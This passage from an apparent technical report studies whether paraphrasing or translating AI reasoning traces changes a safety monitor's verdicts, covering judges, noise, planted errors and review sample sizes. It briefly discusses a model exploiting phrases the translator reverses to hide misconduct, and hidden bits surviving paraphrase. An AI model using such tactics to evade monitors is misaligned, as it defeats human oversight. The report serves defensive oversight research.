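For the shorter, simpler sentences, Nguyen and colleagues used a program that looks for negation words. It agreed with humans on 96.5% of 800 translations. It erred in the opposite direction, accepting one reversal that humans rejected and rejecting 27 translations that they accepted. An overseer could add such a program as an extra check, since it takes little computation, but shouldn't let it overrule the judge.

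A judge's default answer also matters. *Towards Reliable Machine Translation* (2026) includes a prompt for labeling a translation as either "error" or "no error", with flipped negation and strengthened or weakened statements listed among the critical errors. The model is instructed to choose "no error" if uncertain. This default reduces false alarms and is suitable when errors are common enough to find some other way. But if a judge is uncertain about a decisive sentence in a trace, that sentence should go to a stronger check.

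An overseer could extend the polarity question to cover more changes that reverse a verdict. For each important action or approval, the judge would read one text at a time and say whether the writer affirms it, denies it, considers it possible, imagines it hypothetically or doesn't mention it. A program would then compare the labels for the two texts. This would catch a hypothesis that had become a plan, which a choice between affirmative and negated would miss. Reading the texts separately also prevents the judge from interpreting an ambiguous original to match the copy. Nobody appears to have tested this version on reasoning traces.

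### When the checker shares the rewriter's mistakes

A model that misinterprets a sentence while translating it may misinterpret it again while checking the translation. If it reads "hold the migration" as an instruction to continue, it will not flag a translation with that meaning. Using the same model to translate and check is therefore likely to catch careless slips but not misinterpretations.

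Metzger's results suggest that using a different model as the checker isn't always enough. One panel of judges came from the same class of models as the translators, though no judge scored its own output. This panel was clearly worse at finding errors than a panel of stronger models using the same kind of prompt, perhaps because its judges struggled with the same passages as the translators. An overseer should prefer a checker that is stronger than the rewriter and comes from a different developer, although Metzger's comparison directly supports only the preference for a stronger checker.

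Training can also make related models behave differently. Oksanen used the same base model for the back-translator that concealed errors and for a checker that read both texts and reported differences. The checker was trained on planted errors and caught most of those in the test, though it was weak on units and on kinds of number change it had not seen. But Oksanen found that most of its alarms on real Finnish translations were false, often because Finnish expresses the same meaning differently, so the test with planted errors had made the checker look more practical than it was.

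Testing a checker on planted errors can also miss blind spots that it shares with the translator. When a researcher deletes a "not" from a good translation, the translator has already interpreted the sentence correctly, so even a checker built on the same model has a fair chance of catching the error. Suppose a checker catches 95% of planted reversals, but 40 of every 100 real ones come from misinterpretations it shares with the translator. If it misses those 40 and catches 95% of the rest, it catches about 57 of the 100. To measure the real catch rate, the overseer needs reversals that the translator made by itself, which are rare and must be found without the checker.

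## Measuring fidelity in a working oversight system

The most direct way to test whether a rewriter and its checks work well enough together is to run the monitor on both the original traces and the rewritten copies and count how often its verdict changes. Overseers can then use planted inversions and human review to find errors that this comparison misses.

### Counting changed verdicts

The overseer gives the monitor the same instructions for the original and rewritten traces and counts changes in each direction separately. Bad traces flagged in the original but cleared in the rewritten version are lost detections, and good traces cleared in the original but flagged in the rewritten version are new false alarms. A high overall agreement rate can hide serious failures. If 1% of traces are bad and the rewriting disguises all of them, the verdicts could still match on 99% of traces.

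A random sample of 1,000 such traces would contain only about ten bad ones, so the overseer has to add more. OpenAI's monitorability study includes 13 evaluations in 24 environments, which could supply some. A monitor may read Chinese less well than English, so a verdict that changes after translation could reflect the monitor's weaker Chinese rather than a flaw in the translation. People who read Chinese should therefore decide the correct verdict for at least some of the originals.

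#### Subtracting the monitor's own noise

Language models can give different verdicts on identical text, even at temperature 0, the setting that turns off deliberate randomness. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that two small OpenAI models changed their verdicts 2.8% and 7.9% of the time at this setting. *Jagged Judges* (2026) gives a range of 2% to 9% for frontier models, including runs with a random string added to the prompt. The overseer therefore has to run the monitor on the originals more than once and calculate:

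excess changes = share of verdicts that change from original to copy − share that change between two runs on the original

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, used this method on models that judge whether an agent acted safely. They kept the record of the agent's actions fixed and reworded the safety policy, after three annotators had agreed that each rewording kept its meaning. GPT-5.4-mini changed 7% to 9% of its verdicts for each kind of rewording, but it also changed 6.8% on identical text, so the excess was 1.1 percentage points. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.7% on identical text, and its excess was 3.6 points. Without the subtraction, GPT-5.4-mini would have looked less stable than Claude Haiku 4.5.

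A noisier monitor also requires more traces. To measure the excess to within half a percentage point, an overseer would need roughly 19,500 traces with a monitor as noisy as GPT-5.4-mini, but only 2,100 with one as steady as Claude Haiku 4.5. These estimates treat the two comparisons as independent. The true numbers are probably lower, because verdicts on the same borderline traces tend to vary in both.

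A method that takes less compute is to rerun the monitor only on the traces whose verdicts changed, five times on each version. If the monitor had a 50% chance of flagging each version, it would give five identical verdicts on one and five opposite verdicts on the other for only one trace in 512, on average. Someone can then read the few traces that show this pattern and look for the sentence that changed the verdict.

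The overseer should start with traces that the monitor flags in most of several runs. A single run will also flag some borderline traces that the monitor would clear the next time even if the wording stayed the same, and these would be miscounted as catches lost to paraphrasing or translation. Weng and colleagues used the majority verdict from three runs.

Overseers also need a rule for missing verdicts. In Weng and colleagues' study, Gemini 3 Flash returned unreadable output for 153 comparisons. Counting these as changed verdicts raises its excess from 7.6% to 26.6%. If the deployed system would let a trace through when the monitor returns no readable verdict, the overseer should count that failure as a cleared trace.

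#### Checking that the monitor reads the reasoning

The overseer should first confirm that the monitor can tell good original reasoning from bad. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had eight models look for errors in 237 physics solutions. DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged 94.5% of the solutions and did no better than chance at telling sound ones from faulty ones, so its verdicts would hardly change under any paraphrase.

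Giving the monitor extra information during a test can also hide damage done by translation. When Yeadon and colleagues told seven of the models that a solution's wrong answer was the known correct one, the share of faulty solutions they flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when they were given the true answer, even though the reasoning was the same. A monitor that relies this heavily on a reference answer might reach the same verdict even if translation had badly distorted the reasoning. The test should therefore give the monitor only the information it will have in use.

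A rewriting that works for one monitoring question may fail for another. Anwar and colleagues encoded reasoning traces with Rot13, a cipher that replaces letters but leaves digits alone. Another model could still use the encoded traces to predict answers, but it became much worse at spotting where the original model had written that it was being evaluated. An overseer who changes the monitor's instructions should repeat the fidelity test.

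### What published tests have found

Nobody appears to have published a complete test of whether paraphrasing or translating reasoning traces changes an overseer's verdict. The closest evidence on paraphrased traces comes from *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, which used GPT-5.1 to check whether paraphrases kept the original meaning. It judged 98 of 100 science traces equivalent to their paraphrases, but only 93 of 100 maths traces and 92 of 100 logic traces. The researchers found that paraphrasing sometimes lost subtle points in more complex arguments. Most of these losses might not affect a safety verdict, but the figures don't show how many would.

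There is less evidence on summaries. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) warns that a summary may leave out hedging and self-correction, and leaves the effect on oversight to future work. Yeadon and colleagues cite a study by Algaba and others, which found that the usefulness of summaries and full traces for predicting correct answers depended heavily on the reader's capability and whether it saw the prompt. A summary that works well for one monitor may therefore be inadequate for another.

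Several studies have measured how verdicts change when other kinds of text are translated. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) translates the user's request to test models that allow or block an agent's actions. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026) measures how often a model changes its preference between two answers when the language changes. *Not Safe for All* (2026) compares moderation decisions on image-generator prompts before and after translation into another form and back.

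| Study | Text that changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Weng and colleagues | Safety policy, reworded | Up to 7.6% above noise |
| *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* | User's request, translated | Up to 12.1% |
| *Does the Judge Prefer English?* | Answers being compared, in another language | 10.7–14.4% |
| *Not Safe for All* | Image prompts, translated and back | 1.1% |

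The 1.1% is encouraging but may be too low for a one-way translation, because translating back can restore a meaning that the first translation lost. The larger figures are probably too high for lost meaning alone to explain, since a strong translator reverses perhaps 0.1% to 1% of negated sentences. Much of the change may come from noise and from monitors that respond to wording or language. The cause makes little difference to safety, since the monitor misses the danger either way, but it does affect the remedy, which may be a better monitor rather than a better translator.

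The direction of the changes also varied. In the agent-guard study, only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters had statistically significant falls in detection. One of these, Nemotron Nano 9B, had a detection rate 3.1 percentage points lower for requests in German than in English, and 7.4 points lower for requests in Amharic. Other guards blocked harmless steps that they had allowed in English.

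Paraphrasing a response can disrupt a judge's verdict as much as translating it. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) tests six LLM judges on rewritten versions of the same responses. Their verdicts on whether a response contained a refusal, a warning or an explanation showed only low to moderate consistency across paraphrases, often lower than across translations.

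### Planting inversions

The changed-verdict test measures how often rewriting misleads the monitor, but not how often the overseer's checks would catch it. To measure that, the overseer can take 300 copies that people have confirmed are faithful, reverse one decisive sentence in each, and mix them with untouched copies. The checks should flag only the altered copies. The overseer can also run the monitor on the altered copies to confirm that each reversed sentence was decisive.

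If the checks catch 285 of the 300, the true catch rate for this kind of planted error is probably between 92% and 97%. The rate for one type of error, such as tense, could be lower than that average. Planting 100 examples of each of the ten changes listed earlier in the report would take 1,000 copies. If the checks caught 95 of the 100 examples of one type, the true rate for that type would probably be between about 89% and 98%.

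Small tests give much less precise results. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a RAND tool that plants rule violations in records of agents' work and also tests judges on paraphrases and repeated runs. Three of the four judges tested each caught 14 of 16 planted violations, and the fourth, Claude Opus 4.5, caught 11. With only 16 cases, the true catch rate could be anywhere from 62% to 98% for the first three and from 41% to 89% for Claude Opus 4.5.

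Planting convincing errors also takes human work. Reviewers had to edit 14 of those 16 records, mainly because the safety training of the model making the changes interfered. They edited only 2 of the 16 records that the model had altered to follow the rules. An overseer will probably have the same difficulty when turning an agent's refusal into a plan to do harm.

The overseer should also keep the examples used to adjust a check separate from those used to measure it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* refined its scoring prompt on a few handmade examples, then tested it on a different set of damaged traces. The damage made traces illegible or removed steps, so the test does not show whether the prompt would detect a reversed meaning. Even a well-run test will overstate the catch rate if the checker shares the translator's misreadings, so the overseer also needs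 to look for naturally occurring errors.

### How many sentences people need to review

For translations, the reviewers must be able to read both languages. They should answer yes-or-no questions about polarity, certainty, timing and amounts, because a general quality scale can understate a dangerous change. For example, under the rating instructions in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), a translation that changes "hotwire a car" to "start a car" scores 2 or 3 out of 5, although it loses the suggestion of theft, which could be the only reason to flag the text.

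If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the limit of about 3/*n* for a sample with no errors. Each error found raises the number of cases needed to support the same limit.

| Errors found | Cases needed to show a rate below 1% | Cases needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
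| 1 | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 1,050 | 10,500 |

The same numbers apply to bad traces that the monitor stops catching after rewriting. To show that this happens to fewer than 1% of the bad traces it would otherwise catch, the overseer needs 300 bad traces that the monitor reliably flags in the original, and the monitor must also flag every rewritten copy.

A good translator can easily fail a test that allows no errors. If its true error rate is 0.05%, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of translating 3,000 cases without an error. An overseer who expects an error rate near the limit should plan for a larger sample from the start.

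#### When reviewers disagree

The 3/*n* rule assumes that reviewers find every error. If they find only a fraction *s*, the limit becomes 3/(*n* × *s*). Reviewers who notice 80% of inversions would need 3,750 clean cases instead of 3,000 to support the same limit. A second reviewer helps, but less if both miss the same difficult sentences.

Disputed cases have a larger effect. Suppose two reviewers check 3,000 sentences and disagree about one. The upper limit is 0.1% if that sentence counts as faithful and 0.16% if it counts as an inversion. With five disputed sentences, the limit could be as high as 0.35%. The overseer should report the limit both ways, or count a sentence as wrong whenever either reviewer objects.

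Weng and colleagues used a strict rule of this kind, requiring all three annotators to agree that a reworded policy matched the original on six points, including its exceptions and how strongly it forbade something. The annotators accepted 97% of the rewordings on the first attempt. The 3% they rejected is thirty times the 0.1% target, even though the model that wrote the rewordings was meant to preserve the meaning.

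Annotators disagree far more on broader questions. In a pilot for Yeadon and colleagues' study, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a physics solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on which step was the first wrong one. Disagreement that frequent would make it impossible to establish a rate of one in a thousand.

#### Weighting the sample

Negated, hedged and numerical sentences deserve extra attention because errors in them are more likely to change a verdict. But if reviewers oversample these sentences, the sample's raw error rate won't match the overall rate. Suppose 30% of sentences are negated, 20% are hedged or contain figures, and 50% are neither. Reviewers find three errors in 1,500 negated sentences, two in 1,200 hedged or numerical ones, and none in 300 of the rest. The raw error rate is 0.17%, but weighting each group's rate by its share of all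 sentences gives 0.09%.

The upper limit is much higher than that estimate. Even with no errors found in 300 sentences from the third group, that group's error rate could still be 1%. Because the group makes up half the text, it alone could add 0.5 percentage points to the overall rate. The sample therefore gives a fairly precise error rate for negated sentences but only a rough one for the whole trace. At a minute per sentence, two reviewers would spend about 100 hours on the sample.

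The sentences should also come from many traces. Errors can cluster within a trace, so 3,000 sentences from ten traces provide much less evidence than three sentences from each of 1,000 traces. Yeadon and colleagues had a similar problem because each question had three solutions, so they calculated their error margins by resampling whole questions.

### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose a model produces 10,000 traces, of which 100 are bad, and the monitor catches 90 of those when it reads the originals. Suppose also that rewriting reverses the decisive sentence in 2% of bad traces and makes 0.5% of good ones look bad. The monitor would then miss about 2 of the 90 bad traces it caught before and raise about 50 new false alarms among the 9,900 good ones.

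| Assumptions | Catches lost | False alarms gained |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 1.8 | 50 |
| Only 10 traces are bad, and the monitor catches 9 of them | 0.2 | 50 |
| Rewriting makes only 0.05% of good traces look bad | 1.8 | 5 |
| Errors favour clearing traces: 4% of bad ones, 0.1% of good ones | 3.6 | 10 |
| Rewriting reverses the decisive sentence in 10% of bad traces | 9 | 50 |
| Rewriting reverses it in half of bad traces | 45 | 50 |

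In the first case, the monitor misses 10 bad traces even without rewriting, so improving the monitor could prevent more harm than improving the translator. In the fourth case, the number of changed verdicts falls from about 51 to 14 but the number of lost catches doubles, so the result would look better to someone who tracked only changed verdicts. A shift like the one toward accepting loan applications after heavy paraphrasing could have this effect.

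The last case could arise if a model learned which phrases the translator gets wrong and used them when it had something to hide. A low error rate on ordinary traces does not protect against this. Schulz argues that when safety depends on a monitor catching a deployed model, developers should assume the model may have read detailed descriptions of how to evade it. The overseer should therefore also have people or models search for wording whose meaning the rewriter reliably reverses.

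### Design choices that limit the harm

Storing the original next to each copy costs little and lets investigators check an alarm or order a second translation. But if the overseer misses a problem in the copy that it would have caught in the original, the stored original helps only if someone reopens the cleared trace. The overseer could set aside a few hours each week for bilingual reviewers to read a random sample of cleared traces.

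An overseer can flag a trace if the monitor flags either the original or the rewritten version. In the worked example, this rule would keep all 90 catches, because the monitor would still flag the originals. It would not remove the 50 extra false alarms, and it would roughly double the amount of text the monitor reads. With paraphrased traces, the rule also helps if hidden wording in the original caused the monitor to clear it, because the monitor might still flag the paraphrase.

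The rule is less useful for translation if the monitor reads the original language badly, as some of the small agent guards might. Noise also adds false alarms, because the monitor checks every harmless trace twice and could flag it either time. At the rates Weng and colleagues measured, 70 to 680 verdicts in 10,000 would differ between two runs on identical text. In up to half of these, the second run would flag a trace that the first did not. Ordinary traces would probably produce fewer extra flags, because many of the cases in that study were deliberately ambiguous. Running the monitor again before calling an investigator would remove some of the extra alarms.

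Lighter paraphrasing preserved more content in Anwar and colleagues' experiment but removed fewer hidden signals. It suits an overseer who is more worried about lost meaning than about hidden signals. Translation can't be made lighter in the same way, but instructions can discourage the translator from tidying the text. The translation prompt in *'Ghaib in Translation' aka Unseen Harm* (2026), a study of hate speech in Urdu, includes the instruction "do not soften or sanitise".

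A paraphraser can avoid reversing negated sentences by copying them word for word, but any hidden signals in those sentences then survive. If 90 sentences in a 300-sentence trace were negated and each hid one bit in a choice between two synonyms, 90 bits would get through, far more than the 2 or fewer that full paraphrasing usually left in an answer. Copying only the negated clause would reduce the leak. Neither method would prevent a paraphraser from reversing a sentence such as "Hold the migration", which has no negation word.

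A translator can print each negated Chinese clause beside its English translation so that a bilingual reviewer can check those clauses first. Figures are easier to check because the translator can copy digits and units exactly, and a simple program can confirm that the same ones appear in both versions. This takes almost no extra work and gives up little protection against hidden messages, since a faithful paraphrase has to keep the amounts anyway.
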